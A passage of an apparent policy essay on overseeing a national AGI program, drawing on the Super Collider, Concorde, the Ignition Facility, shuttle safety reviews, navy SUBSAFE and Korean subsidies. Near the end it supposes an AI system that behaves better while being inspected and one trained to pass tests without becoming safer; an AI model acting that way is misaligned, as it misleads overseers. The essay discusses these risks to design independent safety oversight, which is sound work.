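Cost control also depends on whether an overrun takes money from other programs. The law requires the department to report which programs lost money to cover one. When the Air Force has to give up aircraft to pay for a missile, its leaders have a reason to control the missile's cost, and officials who depend on the other programs have a reason to question it. If Congress adds to the total budget instead, nobody in the department loses anything. A national AGI program with its own appropriation might have no rivals inside its agency, which would make it easy for officials to find that it has a higher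 priority than whatever it displaces.

For any single program, the most useful evidence of whether it could be stopped would be a statement, written before work began, of the cost or test result at which officials would end it. Nunn-McCurdy sets the percentage that triggers a review but leaves the grounds for termination to the secretary at the time. Certification depends mostly on whether the program is "essential," a term with no defined threshold. If officials can't describe any result that would make a program inessential, no overrun or failed test is likely to persuade them to end it.

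## Large public projects that were cancelled, and one that was not

Congress has sometimes ended very large technical programs after spending heavily on them. The best-known case is the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas that would have been the world's most expensive purely scientific instrument. By the time Congress stopped it in October 1993, it had cost the federal government $1.6 billion and the state of Texas $409 million, according to Physics Today's *After Agonizing Death in the Family, Particle Physics Faces Grim Future* (1994). Workers had by then dug nearly 15 miles of tunnel.

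### The Super Collider's rising price

The Superconducting Super Collider was to send two beams of protons around a 54-mile underground ring and smash them together. Physicists hoped the collisions would reveal the Higgs boson, a particle that would help explain why matter has mass. President Reagan endorsed the project in January 1987, and its estimated cost doubled over the next six years.

| Date | Estimated total cost | Basis |
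|---|---|---|
| 1987 | $5.3 billion | The Energy Department's first estimate for Congress, with completion in 1996 |
| 1989 | $5.9 billion | The figure Congress accepted when it funded construction |
| January 1991 | $8.25 billion | An improved design, with completion in 1999 |
| June 1993 | More than $11 billion | Costs left out in 1991, plus a three-year delay |

Most of the last increase was foreseeable. A GAO director told Congress that the 1991 estimate left out about $1.2 billion that the department expected to fund from other sources, including nearly half the cost of the two large detectors needed to study the collisions (Rezendes 1993, *Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion*). The delay added at least $1.6 billion more.

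The delay came from President Clinton's first budget, which cut the project's annual funding to save money and stretched out the work. The project's laboratory had already calculated that a limit of $650 million a year would add 18 months and $570 million, and that at $550 million a year the project would never finish, because overhead and inflation would eventually absorb most of the money. Clinton's plan provided $551 million for 1995 and only slightly more in each of the next two years. The department's project director then put the expectation of a rescue in writing, telling the laboratory to plan on receiving whatever it needed after 1998 to finish by 2003.

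The project's accounts were also unreliable. GAO's *Super Collider Is Over Budget and Behind Schedule* (1993) found that the main construction subcontractor was 51 percent over its baseline cost and 19 percent behind schedule. The contractor running the project still reported a small net saving because it had left out cost increases it knew about. To stay within the baseline, the department considered dropping or postponing parts of the detectors. An AGI program under a similar cap might postpone safety tests, since a model can run without them.

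Earlier attempts to set a limit had failed. According to AIP's *Looking Back* (1993), a senior Energy Department official said in 1989 that the government would build the collider for $5.9 billion or not at all. In 1990 the House passed a bill to cap federal spending at $5 billion, and the project's own supporters backed it. By January 1991 the department was planning on $5.6 billion of federal money.

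GAO predicted in *Concerns About the Superconducting Super Collider* (April 1992) that Congress would become more likely to continue the project as the investment grew, even if costs rose and other countries didn't help. Ten weeks later, the House voted 232 to 181 to end it. The Senate saved the project that year and tried again in 1993, but in October the House voted 282 to 143 against it and the Senate agreed to end it.

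GAO made a reasonable prediction, but it assumed that spending would bring the project closer to completion. Past spending protects a project only if it reduces what remains to be paid, and the collider's remaining cost rose from $5.3 billion in 1987 to about $9 billion by the summer of 1993, after roughly $2 billion of spending. GAO's *Superconducting Super Collider* (1994) gives the department's much lower estimate for shutting it down, $568 million before any settlement with Texas. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, had already paid most of the cost of the first bomb by the spring of 1945.

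### How the collider lost its supporters

The Energy Department let states compete for the collider, and 25 proposed a total of 43 sites. During the contest, legislators from all 25 states had a reason to favor the project. Two days after the 1988 election, the department chose Waxahachie, Texas. The House minority leader, Robert Michel of Illinois, told reporters that anger over the choice "may lead some of us to reconsider our support," according to Physics Today.

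That anger only partly explains the cancellation. In 1989, when legislators from the losing states already knew the result, the House voted 331 to 92 to go ahead with construction. But those legislators had less reason to be patient when the price rose.

Supporters of the SSC tried to spread its benefits. The SSC laboratory boasted of some 20,000 orders in 46 states, worth nearly $800 million, or only about $40,000 each. Kevles notes in *Good-bye to the SSC* that most of the procurement money went to just five states. The space station had many of the same problems but supported far more jobs in more places, which AIP gave as a reason it survived. Even so, it survived in the House by a single vote in June 1993. The station also had foreign partners, so jobs may not fully explain its survival.

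A 1990 budget law capped the part of the budget that paid for research, so money for the collider could come at the expense of other fields. This gave other scientists a reason to object, and several prominent physicists told Congress that their own fields produced more for less money. Such competition for funds can make even a rich funder refuse to pay.

Kevles points out that returning members of the House opposed the collider by 200 to 111, so the opposition did not come only from the 113 newly elected members, whom many people blamed. The new members had campaigned on cutting spending and voted against it by almost three to one.

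### No partners and no enemy

The Energy Department counted on $1.7 billion from other countries, mainly Japan, to help build the collider. GAO's *Foreign Contributions to the Superconducting Super Collider* (1992) found that the department had received about $15 million. Riordan (2016) argues that other countries had little reason to pay because the Reagan administration had promoted the project from the start as a way to restore American leadership over Europe. Congress also wanted foreign money without giving up jobs or control of the technology.

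In early 1993 the energy secretary circulated a draft letter for Clinton to send, asking Japan's prime minister for $1 billion for the collider. The National Security Council objected that Japan might think Washington cared more about the collider than about Japanese help with other problems, such as aid to Russia. Clinton never sent the letter.

The end of the Cold War removed the best argument for the United States to pay for the collider alone. Senator Dave Durenberger said he would have continued funding it if the country had been competing scientifically with a power like the Soviet Union and the project had improved national security. The remaining competitor was CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, which was planning a smaller machine called the Large Hadron Collider. CERN was a friendly rival, so opponents of the Texas project asked why American physicists didn't join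 it and save taxpayers billions.

The collider's problems were also unusually visible. At a conference that Riordan described, the historian Robert Crease compared the laboratory to a fishbowl, because the public could follow almost every major decision. Members of Congress could understand that an accounting system was missing even if they couldn't judge the physics.

### Two supersonic airliners

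Britain and France agreed in November 1962 to build Concorde, a supersonic airliner. President Kennedy announced an American competitor in June 1963, and Boeing later won the contract to design it. Both projects were meant to win prestige and airline orders, and both faced doubts about noise and operating costs. Congress stopped funding the American aircraft in March 1971, before Boeing had completed a prototype. Concorde and a Soviet supersonic airliner had both already flown, so being behind in a race for prestige and sales did not protect the American project.

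Concorde survived much more determined opposition within the British government. In The National Archives' *Briefing notes for the Prime Minister* (1964), an official told Alec Douglas-Home that it would probably be rational to drop the project. The estimated cost had reached at least £275 million, and Britain's state airline would get another aircraft it did not want. But the official thought cancellation was politically impractical because France was determined to go ahead and Concorde had become a symbol of modernization at home. Past spending was not the obstacle, since the official expected it to reach no more than £30 million to £50 million by the end of the year and thought Britain could write off its half.

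The incoming Labour government tried to cancel it anyway that autumn. Johnman and Lynch (2002), in *A Treaty too Far*, describe this as part of an effort to deal with a large balance-of-payments deficit by ending expensive prestige projects. The obstacle was the treaty, the UK Government's *Agreement regarding the Development and Production of a Civil Supersonic Transport Aircraft* (1963). Its seven short articles divided the work, the costs and the proceeds of sales equally between the two countries. They set no cost limit and included no provision for either side to withdraw. A committee of officials was to supervise progress, but it could propose only measures needed "to ensure the carrying out of the programme."

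Harold Wilson, the prime minister, later recalled being told that if Britain withdrew from Concorde, France could finish the aircraft and take Britain to the International Court of Justice, which would almost certainly make Britain pay half the cost. An example with invented figures shows why this advice was so powerful. Suppose finishing Concorde costs another £250 million and sales will bring each country £50 million. If Britain stays, it pays £125 million and loses £75 million overall. If it could leave without paying, it would lose nothing more. But if it leaves and still owes half the cost, it loses £125 million, so it stays in a project that it expects to lose money.

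The treaty worked much like the arrangement in Li's model, in which refinancing goes ahead if either side wants it. The two governments could have agreed to stop, but either one could make it very expensive for the other to leave. France seems to have used this leverage. *Concord Pact* (The Press, December 1964) relayed a report that President de Gaulle would not allow talks about changing the program until Britain promised in writing to continue. Britain confirmed in January 1965 that it would stay.

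The treaty also made the project difficult to control later. Hansard (1973) records a minister telling Parliament that the treaty had no break clause. When another member asked how far costs would have to rise before the aircraft counted as a redesign under the agreement, the minister replied that the treaty had no provision on this. Concorde entered service in 1976, but only the British and French national airlines bought it.

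The two projects differed in more than the treaty. A British government normally controls its majority in Parliament, while Congress can vote against a project that the president wants, as it did in 1971. Joint projects also don't always bind their partners. History Today describes a combat aircraft that Britain and France planned together in the same years under a memorandum of understanding, which was much easier to abandon than a treaty. France left that project in 1967.

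### When spending spreads too widely to stop

*The Technology Pork Barrel* (Cohen, Noll and colleagues, 1991) examines six federal projects meant to produce commercially useful technology: the American airliner, NASA's communications satellites, the space shuttle, the Clinch River breeder reactor, synthetic fuel from coal, and solar cells. In an interview with Michaud (*LINDA R. COHEN, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*), Cohen agreed that only the satellites were worth their cost. The government had cut that program in 1973, so good results did not guarantee continued funding, just as they had not for Hungarian firms.

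The book argues that a project's political support depends on the stage it has reached. Research costs relatively little and employs few people, so it has few defenders in Congress. When a program begins building a large demonstration plant or vehicle, spending rises sharply and reaches many more districts. Legislators then have a reason to support it for the jobs, even if the research has gone badly. The best time to stop a poor project is therefore just before large-scale construction, but politicians often want to build early because they need visible results sooner than the research can provide them.

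Cohen and colleagues published the book two years before Congress ended the Super Collider, so the collider offers a partial test of its argument. Congress cancelled the project after construction had begun, which suggests that where the money goes matters more than how much is spent. Cancellation is easier when a few states receive most of the contracts and the rest mainly pay. Six projects and the collider are too few to show how many districts a program needs to be safe from cancellation.

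An AGI program could reach that point quickly. Its research might take place at one or two secure sites, but it would also need data centers, power plants and transmission lines, which officials could spread across the states. If construction started early, the program would have many local defenders before anyone knew whether its methods worked.

### The case for patience

The National Ignition Facility in California missed its main deadline, kept its funding and eventually succeeded. It fires 192 lasers at a target holding a tiny capsule of hydrogen fuel, and was built to reach ignition, the point at which the fusing hydrogen releases more energy than the lasers deliver. Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility likely to miss target success date again* (2012) reported that its cost had grown from $1.1 billion to $3.5 billion and its completion had slipped from 2002 to 2009. It then cost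 about $450 million a year to run.

The laboratory had promised ignition by September 30, 2012. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* warned in 2010 that early success was unlikely. It also found that the laboratory had taken four years to set up the outside review committee advisers had recommended, and that the committee might not give candid advice because of who directed it.

When the National Ignition Facility (NIF) missed its deadline for ignition, the main technical problem was that the computer models had been wrong. The fuel capsule's outer layer either failed to compress the fuel fast enough or mixed with it. An official at the federal nuclear weapons agency admitted in Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility's failure to achieve ignition* that the schedule had depended on the models.

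A review panel nonetheless urged the government to continue. Physics Today's *Ignition effort may be slowed as Livermore facility misses milestone* reported the panel's argument that a deadline for a particular discovery at a particular cost "is often unrealistic!" Its chairman, Alvin Trivelpiece, was an experienced physicist and administrator, but as an official he had persuaded Reagan to approve the Super Collider. A funder that wants a skeptical review might choose a chairman with less history of backing expensive projects.

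The agency did change the program. It stopped promising a date for ignition and spent more effort finding out why the models had failed. According to the American Nuclear Society, the delay also made the laboratory's ambitious timetable for a fusion power plant untenable. In 2016 the agency set a new goal of determining by 2020 whether the machine could ever reach ignition and, if not, why. Physics Today's *NIF may never ignite, DOE admits* (2016) called this less ambitious. The new goal was certainly easier to meet, but it was also more honest, because it allowed for the possibility that the machine would never reach ignition.

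On December 5, 2022, ten years after the deadline, the lasers delivered about 2 megajoules of energy to the target and the fusion reaction released about 3. At the 2012 spending rate, a decade of operation would have cost $4.5 billion, more than the facility cost to build.

Military need is probably the main reason the funding lasted. The United States no longer tests nuclear weapons by exploding them, so weapons scientists use the lasers to study materials under extreme conditions. Slides by Quintenz, an official at the weapons agency, list research on plutonium and radiation effects among the uses of the agency's fusion facilities. This work continued after the failure to ignite. In 2012 the House and Senate appropriations committees expressed concern and asked for a report, but American Security Project noted that they continued to support the pursuit of ignition. The expensive construction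 was also finished, so Congress only had to decide each year whether to keep funding a working laboratory.

The eventual success is a good argument against ending every late project, consistent with the trade-off between discipline and patience. It doesn't show that patience usually succeeds, because projects that never work get less attention than those that work after a long wait. The officials who wrote the 2016 report did not know whether theirs would ever work. The Super Collider might also have succeeded. CERN's machine went over budget by more than half but was not cancelled, and physicists used it to find the Higgs boson in 2012 at about half its design energy, far below the energy planned for the Texas machine.

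### Which conditions an AGI program would share

| Condition | Super Collider | American airliner | Concorde | Ignition facility | Likely AGI program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | Friendly, with Europe | For prestige and sales | For prestige and sales | Weak | Hostile, with China |
| Secrecy | Very little | Little | Some, over costs | Partial | Probably high for test results |
| Spread of contracts | Mostly five states | Boeing and its suppliers | Two countries | A few laboratories | Potentially many states |
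| Treaty partners | None | None | France | None | None so far |
| Military need | None | None | None | Strong | Strong |
| Result | Cancelled in 1993 | Cancelled in 1971 | Finished | Funding continued | |

An AGI program would have the dangerous rival and the military purpose that Durenberger found lacking in the Super Collider. It would also be harder to examine. Congress learned of the collider's overruns from public audits and hearings, which outside critics could also use. If an AGI program kept its results secret, its critics would have much less evidence.

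The program would resemble the collider most closely in its cost. If each new system needed several times as much computing power as the last, the remaining cost could keep growing, as the collider's did, and Congress might eventually refuse to pay. Refusing would also be easier if private AI laboratories were still operating, because members could ask why the government didn't buy what it needed from them, much as opponents of the collider asked about joining CERN. Merging the laboratories into the program would remove that alternative.

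If the United States invited allies to share the costs, they might insist on seeing safety results, which would make the program less secret. But an agreement like the Concorde treaty could require a country that left over serious safety doubts to keep paying for the work it objected to, and that work would continue without it.

The patience that helped the ignition facility also carried little safety risk. When a capsule failed to ignite, the public lost money but nobody outside the laboratory was in danger. If Congress gave an AGI program ten extra years, that might be good for safety if the staff used the time for testing, since they would have less reason to hurry. It would be much riskier if they spent those years running systems they did not yet understand.

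## Safety reviews at NASA and in the American nuclear navy

The Space Shuttle and the American nuclear navy don't fit the idea that soft budgets lead directly to weak safety reviews and tight budgets to stricter ones. NASA ran the shuttle on a shrinking budget through the 1990s, and its managers kept approving launches despite a fault that eventually destroyed the shuttle Columbia. The navy protected its submarine safety program from most budget pressure, and in the program's first 50 years the navy lost no submarine that the program had certified.

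### Challenger and the flight readiness review

NASA's main safety check was the flight readiness review it held before each shuttle launch. The contractor for each major part reported to a NASA project office, which reported to the managers of the shuttle program, who reported to headquarters. A serious fault could carry a "launch constraint," which was supposed to stop further launches until engineers had fixed the fault or had good reason to think it would not recur.

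The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, known as the Rogers Commission, traced it to a joint in one of the booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, and putty shielded them from the burning fuel. The designers did not expect hot gas to touch the rings.

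Gas damaged a ring on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. A year later NASA accepted that the second ring was not a reliable backup, so the joint broke a rule against relying on a single part. Headquarters waived the rule in March 1983, a week before the next launch. After more damage in 1984, engineers calculated that the gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a test had shown that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. NASA kept flying on that margin of about 5 percent. In April 1985 a ring in another kind of joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed.

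Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, responded by imposing a launch constraint. But he could also waive it, and he did so for six launches in a row. Headquarters apparently never knew the constraint existed. Five days before Challenger's last launch, staff mistakenly recorded the problem as closed. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, had asked for the closure while its engineers were still looking for a solution. Asked why, one of them told the Rogers Commission, "Because I was asked to do it."

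One of NASA's tests made the damage more common. Technicians checked the joints for leaks by pumping in air, which blew holes in the putty and gave hot gas a path to the rings. After NASA doubled the test pressure in one type of joint, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12 to 56 percent, and after it doubled the pressure again, the share reached 88 percent. Engineers knew about the holes but accepted them because the higher pressure checked the seal more reliably.

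The night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol engineers warned that cold weather could freeze the rings. *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA center that managed the boosters, says company executives and NASA project managers rejected a delay. They had compared only the flights with damaged rings, which showed no clear pattern by temperature. Including the undamaged flights would have revealed one, because rings had suffered damage on all four flights at 63 degrees Fahrenheit or below but on only 3 of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven flights with damage would include all four of the coldest was about 1 in 300. Challenger's joint was about 31 degrees. The Rogers Commission found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to that night's discussion.

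### Columbia and the February 2004 deadline

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck the shuttle's wing. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) describes a history much like that of the O-rings. The original design rules allowed no foam to come off the part of the tank from which it could hit the shuttle. Yet on the first shuttle flight, in 1981, debris damaged Columbia so badly that NASA had to replace more than 300 heat-resistant tiles. In 1988 debris knocked a tile off Atlantis, and the shuttle may have survived only because a thick aluminum plate lay underneath. As more flights landed safely, managers came to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem.

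The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this acceptance of events that are not supposed to happen the "normalization of deviance." Unlike someone taking a deliberate gamble, a manager who has come to see a fault as normal doesn't feel that he is taking a risk, so the threat of punishment may do little to change his mind.

In October 2002 a chunk of foam about a foot long hit one of Atlantis's boosters. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the strike as an "in-flight anomaly," which NASA would have had to resolve before the next launch. Managers gave it a lesser label, and the deadline for explaining it slipped until after two more flights, the second of which was Columbia's. At the readiness review for the first of those flights, NASA noted on a slide that foam had not caused dangerous damage in 112 flights. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 112 safe flights are compatible,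 at the 95 percent confidence level, with a risk of up to about 2.6 percent per flight.

After foam hit Columbia, engineers asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove the shuttle was in danger without the images that might have shown it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought NASA should instead have required proof that the shuttle was safe. The Rogers Commission had made the same criticism of the Challenger launch 17 years earlier.

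NASA's budget lost 13 percent of its purchasing power between 1993 and 2002, while the government's total discretionary spending gained more than 25 percent. The shuttle program lost about 40 percent over roughly the same decade, and its workforce fell from 30,091 to 17,462. One reason for the shuttle cuts was the International Space Station. In 1994 the White House budget office ordered NASA to cover any station overrun from its human spaceflight budget, in which the shuttle was the only other large program. In 1997 alone, NASA moved $190 million from the shuttle to the station. The station's soft budget constraint made the shuttle's harder, and NASA rejected or put off most of the shuttle's proposed safety upgrades.

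By 2001 the White House and Congress had lost patience with the station, which was late and over budget. They put it on probation, and NASA hoped to regain their confidence by launching a section called Node 2 on February 19, 2004. In late 2002, meeting that date required ten launches in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. By December 2002 the schedule had no slack left, and managers were skipping or postponing some tests that they had once called requirements. The board concluded that the deadline probably influenced the decision to keep flying after the October foam strike.

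The White House and Congress did roughly what critics of soft budgets recommend. They told NASA that future support for a program that had overspent would depend on its results, and NASA believed them. But they monitored the deadline and the budget rather than the shuttle's foam. Shuttle managers could save time by postponing a safety question, and few people outside the program would notice.

NASA had begun to accept foam strikes years before the tight budget and the deadline, so those can't be the whole explanation. Its safety staff also depended for money on the managers they were supposed to check, because the shuttle program decided how much safety work to buy from NASA's centers. One safety official in Houston held overlapping jobs for the program, the center and headquarters, and had to give an independent assessment of his own activities. Of 4,222 parts whose failure could destroy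 a shuttle and its crew, 3,233 had waivers. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* reports that NASA told investigators any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem, but they found that this wasn't true in practice.

### How the navy certifies submarines

The submarine Thresher sank on April 10, 1963, with 129 people aboard. Investigators believed that a pipe joint had burst and that the crew could not empty the ballast tanks fast enough to surface. Two months later the navy created its Submarine Safety Program (SUBSAFE). The program limited each submarine's depth and maneuvers until inspectors had independently certified the vessel. The navy spent the next decade researching safety methods and issued a manual of certification requirements in 1974, according to NAVSEA, the command that now builds and maintains the navy's ships.

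SUBSAFE covers only part of what can go wrong on a submarine. Its purpose, according to the slides *Submarine Safety in the U. S. Navy* (Eccles, 2013), is to give "maximum reasonable assurance" that the hull will keep water out and that the crew can recover from flooding. Sullivan (2003), then head of a NAVSEA engineering office, told Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* that his office sets SUBSAFE's technical requirements. A separate organization checks that submarines comply. The manager of a submarine program can't relax a requirement unless both the engineering office and that organization agree.

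Naval Reactors, which the navy and the Department of Energy run jointly, has similar authority over the nuclear reactors on the navy's ships. Its director serves for at least eight years, longer than a presidential term, so a politician or admiral who dislikes a decision can't easily wait for a more agreeable successor. Naval Reactors also encourages minority opinions, and if nobody dissents, its managers must look for a proposal's weaknesses themselves.

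| | Shuttle program before 2003 | SUBSAFE | Naval Reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided on waivers | Mainly shuttle managers | Technical and compliance offices outside the submarine program | Technical authority separate from program managers |
| Money for safety work | The shuttle program bought it | Largely protected from budget pressure | Separate from program management |
| Evidence | Hazard reports that often relied on judgment and past flights | Compliance with written requirements, which outsiders verify | Formal written recommendations after independent peer review |
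| Record | Two shuttles lost in 113 flights | No certified submarine lost in 50 years | More than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident |

The submarine record comes from Orzalli, a retired admiral who once chaired the SUBSAFE oversight committee. The navy lost another submarine, the Scorpion, in 1968, but if Orzalli is right, it was not SUBSAFE-certified. The reactor record is stronger evidence, because 5,500 years of operation without an accident rule out, at the 95 percent confidence level, an accident risk above about 1 in 1,800 per year of operation.

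The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority to set safety and technical requirements and decide on waivers. Program managers would still manage cost and schedule. Under such a system, Mulloy could not have waived the launch constraint on his own.

The board's third example was the Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded research center that checks whether rockets are ready for air force launches. The launches it checked failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches. The gap suggests that independent checks can work outside the navy, though differences between the rockets may explain some of it.

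All these organizations work for the government whose projects they check, and government regulators have sometimes gone easier on public bodies than on private ones. The navy's arrangement seems to have worked because the reviewers had their own authority and did not depend on the program manager for money. The navy could also accept a refusal more easily, because it could restrict one submarine and send another. NASA had no other vehicle that could carry the station's remaining American parts into orbit.

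Steady funding probably helped too, because a program with money to spare can wait for an inspection. But the navy differed from NASA in so many ways that the comparison can't show how much the money mattered. The board put much of the blame on NASA's culture. An introduction in *NASA Cultures* (2006) repeats a warning that organizational culture is a "slippery concept." An outsider can check who signs the waivers and who pays the reviewers more easily than they can assess a culture.

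### What NASA did with the advice

NASA had received similar advice before. In 1986 the Rogers Commission recommended a headquarters safety office with direct authority throughout the agency. NASA created the office but left each center in control of its own safety staff. In 2002 an outside task force proposed giving independent safety officials one of three "keys" needed for any launch. That December, 27 days before Columbia's final launch, the NASA/Navy Benchmarking Exchange's *NNBE Interim Report* (2002) suggested that NASA consider the navy's way of verifying compliance.

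After the accident, NASA created an independent engineering group, according to BTW Media. Outside reviewers judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the board's 15 recommendations for returning to flight. When flights resumed in July 2005, another large piece of foam came off a different part of the tank. This time NASA stopped flying and redesigned that part.

NASA faced a comparable decision over Orion, the capsule it plans to use to send astronauts to the Moon. According to jatan.space (2026), the capsule's heat shield lost large chunks of material and some of its bolts melted during reentry on the uncrewed Artemis I flight in 2022. Engineers had already attached a heat shield to the capsule for Artemis II, the crewed flight that was to follow. According to National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test*, the material in this shield was even less permeable than in the first. That was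 a concern because gas trapped inside the material had cracked the first shield. Replacing the new shield would have added a long delay to a program that was already late.

NASA took the problem with Orion's heat shield much more seriously than it had taken the foam. The Space Review's *Artemis reentry* (2024) reported that trouble with Orion, including the heat shield, had helped push Artemis II from late 2024 to September 2025. In December 2024 NASA (2024) announced that it would keep the shield, arguing that a new manufacturing process would bring its own uncertainties. It changed the capsule's flight path to reduce the risk and moved the launch to April 2026.

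An independent review team backed the decision. One member, Hill, said in *After critics decry Orion heat shield decision* that two people on the team had at first opposed flying with the shield, but that NASA's tests and openness had persuaded them. Another member, the former astronaut Danny Olivas, told CNN in a story carried by KEYT that it was "a deviant heat shield" that NASA would not want to give its astronauts, but he thought NASA understood the problem.

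NASA's new administrator, Jared Isaacman, reviewed the decision in January 2026. Berger (2026) reported in *Is Orion’s heat shield really safe?* that Isaacman expressed "full confidence" in the shield after briefings and a half-day review with outside experts. But according to an account quoted in Behind the Black's *Isaacman okays flying Artemis-2 manned, despite heat shield questions*, Isaacman opened the meeting by accepting the plan to fly. The former astronaut Charles Camarda, who attended as a critic, wrote in *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* that Isaacman had called the decision final and that NASA did not let Camarda present the case against it.

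NASA had heard dissent earlier in the process, so the meeting alone doesn't show that it ignored its critics. But the review team only advised, and the agency's leaders, who also had to answer for the schedule, made the decision. Pope, a critic interviewed by Scientific American, thought the mission would probably succeed but objected that NASA had neither changed the material nor tested it again without a crew. One safe return could not settle that argument, because even if the risk of failure were 1 in 20, the crew would very likely come home safely.

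NASA was quicker to delay the mission over faults that nobody could dispute. The Space Review's *Accelerating Artemis* (2026) reported that hydrogen leaks interrupted a practice countdown in early 2026 and ended hopes of a February launch, and that NASA later rolled the rocket back for repairs. Sensors can detect a leak, but assessing the heat shield meant judging how damaged material would behave on the next flight.

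### Could an AI gate work like the navy's?

The navy's nuclear safety program began with the first nuclear-powered warship, so the navy had independent controls before the technology was mature. But physicists already understood how a reactor worked, and engineers knew that a submarine had to keep water out. An AI safety authority that copied the navy would have to decide what to require before anyone had a comparable understanding of how an AGI might fail.

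The navy also learned from visible losses, such as the sinking of the Thresher, which left little doubt that submarines needed stricter inspection. Such losses don't guarantee that the lesson lasts, though. NASA lost Challenger publicly and repeated many of the same mistakes with Columbia. Naval Reactors seems to have made better use of the Challenger accident. By 2003 it had taught the lessons to more than 5,000 of its people, while NASA had not used its past accidents to train new engineers. AI failures might be harder to learn from, because people could disagree about whether the system had caused the harm, or the first serious accident could be too large to recover from.

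Testing is probably the most serious difficulty. If an AI system passes 1,000 safety tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, by the same arithmetic as for the foam. Even that limit holds only if the tests resemble real use. An AI system, unlike a submarine, might recognize an inspection and behave better until it ends. And if developers train a system until it passes a particular test, it might learn to pass without becoming safer. The shuttle's leak check had a similar flaw, because it gave engineers confidence in the seals while damaging the putty that protected them.

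An AI authority could still copy the navy's rule that a program manager can't waive a safety requirement on their own. It could also adapt the depth limits that the navy imposed after the Thresher sank, for example by letting a program run a new system only on isolated computers until it had a convincing safety case. Such a restriction disrupts a program less than a complete stop, so a reviewer under pressure may be more willing to impose it. But nobody can calculate how much isolation would make a dangerous AI system safe to run as reliably as the navy could calculate the water pressure on a hull at a given depth.

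## Industrial subsidies tied to performance

The navy had its safety rules enforced by people who did not depend on the program manager for money. Governments that subsidize industry have tried to enforce milestones more simply, by promising money only if a company produces a result. South Korea in the 1970s and NASA in 2007 largely kept to these conditions. Officials in the Chinese city of Wuhan did not, and in 2025 the U.S. government dropped the milestones attached to its grants to the chipmaker Intel.

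### South Korea's export targets

In January 1973 President Park Chung-hee began a drive to build up six industries: steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. The motive was mainly military. The United States had announced in 1969 that it would no longer give its Asian allies direct military support, North Korea was arming, and the South had no arms industry. According to Lane (2025), *Manufacturing Revolutions*, half of all domestic credit consisted of subsidized "policy loans," with interest rates about 5 percentage points below the benchmark, and after 1973 new state lending shifted toward the favored industries. These industries also got tax breaks and exemptions from import duties.

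Support on this scale would normally soften a firm's budget constraint. But the government wanted exports in return, and it aimed for heavy industry to supply half of the country's exports by 1980.

Officials can't fake exports as easily as output or profit. A ministry could make a steel mill look profitable by fixing the price of steel, blocking imports or telling other firms to buy from it, much as the Hungarian state could turn a loss into a profit. But it couldn't make a foreign shipping line order a Korean ship. Foreign buyers compared Korean products with Japanese and European ones, and customs offices abroad counted what arrived. However, a firm could sell abroad at a loss and make up the difference with cheap loans or high prices at home, so exports showed that foreigners wanted a product at the price they paid, but not that it was worth making.

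Many poor countries subsidized industry, but a central claim of the economist Alice Amsden's *Asia's Next Giant* (1989) is that Korea's government demanded performance in return and penalized firms that did badly. It refused to rescue some large, badly managed companies in otherwise healthy industries. For example, it was committed to having a car industry but not to keeping any particular carmaker. Lane notes in VoxDev's *Manufacturing revolutions* that other economists doubt industrial policy did much for East Asian growth.

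Lane tested whether the drive worked by comparing growth in targeted industries with growth in the others. The data cover about 280 narrowly defined industries from 1970 to 1986, roughly 100 of them targeted, and a smaller number of broader industries from 1967. If output tripled in the targeted industries and doubled in the others, for example, the drive would have raised targeted output by half, assuming both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. The two groups did grow at similar rates before 1973, which supports that assumption. Lane also compared Korean industries with the same industries in other countries, in case heavy industry was booming everywhere.

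| Outcome | Targeted industries compared with others |
|---|---|
| Output, narrowly defined industries | About 130% higher |
| Output, broader industries | About 80% higher |
| Output per worker | More than 15% higher |
| Chance of gaining a comparative advantage in exports | 10 percentage points higher |
| Overall productivity of plants, 1980 to 1986 | 0 to 6% higher |

The first estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent range of very roughly 60 to 230 percent, but even the low end is a large effect. Lane found no sign that the drive deprived other industries of investment.

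These results don't show that discipline caused the growth. Lane compared industries that received the whole package with those that didn't, so cheap loans alone might explain the gains. The study also leaves out what the drive cost, as Lane acknowledges.

The export gains took years to appear and were fully visible only after the drive ended with Park's assassination in 1979. A funder that demanded export success by 1975 might have stopped projects that later did well. Foreign lenders had already made this kind of mistake in 1969, when the World Bank and the U.S. Export-Import Bank blocked an early steel mill and the World Bank concluded that Korea had no comparative advantage in steel. Korea later became one of the world's leading steel exporters.

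The government was less strict about debt than about exports. In the 1980s it pushed firms with surplus capacity to merge, and banks under its influence rescheduled or wrote off the debts of failing companies. The Daewoo group had taken over an unfinished shipyard in 1978, during the drive, and the government organized a rescue of the yard in 1989. Daewoo collapsed a decade later. The state-owned Korea Development Bank, which had supplied many of the drive's cheap loans, became the yard's main owner and helped rescue it again in 2015 and 2017. Because the yard sold most of its ships abroad, it could pass an export test even when it needed a bailout.

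### NASA's cargo program

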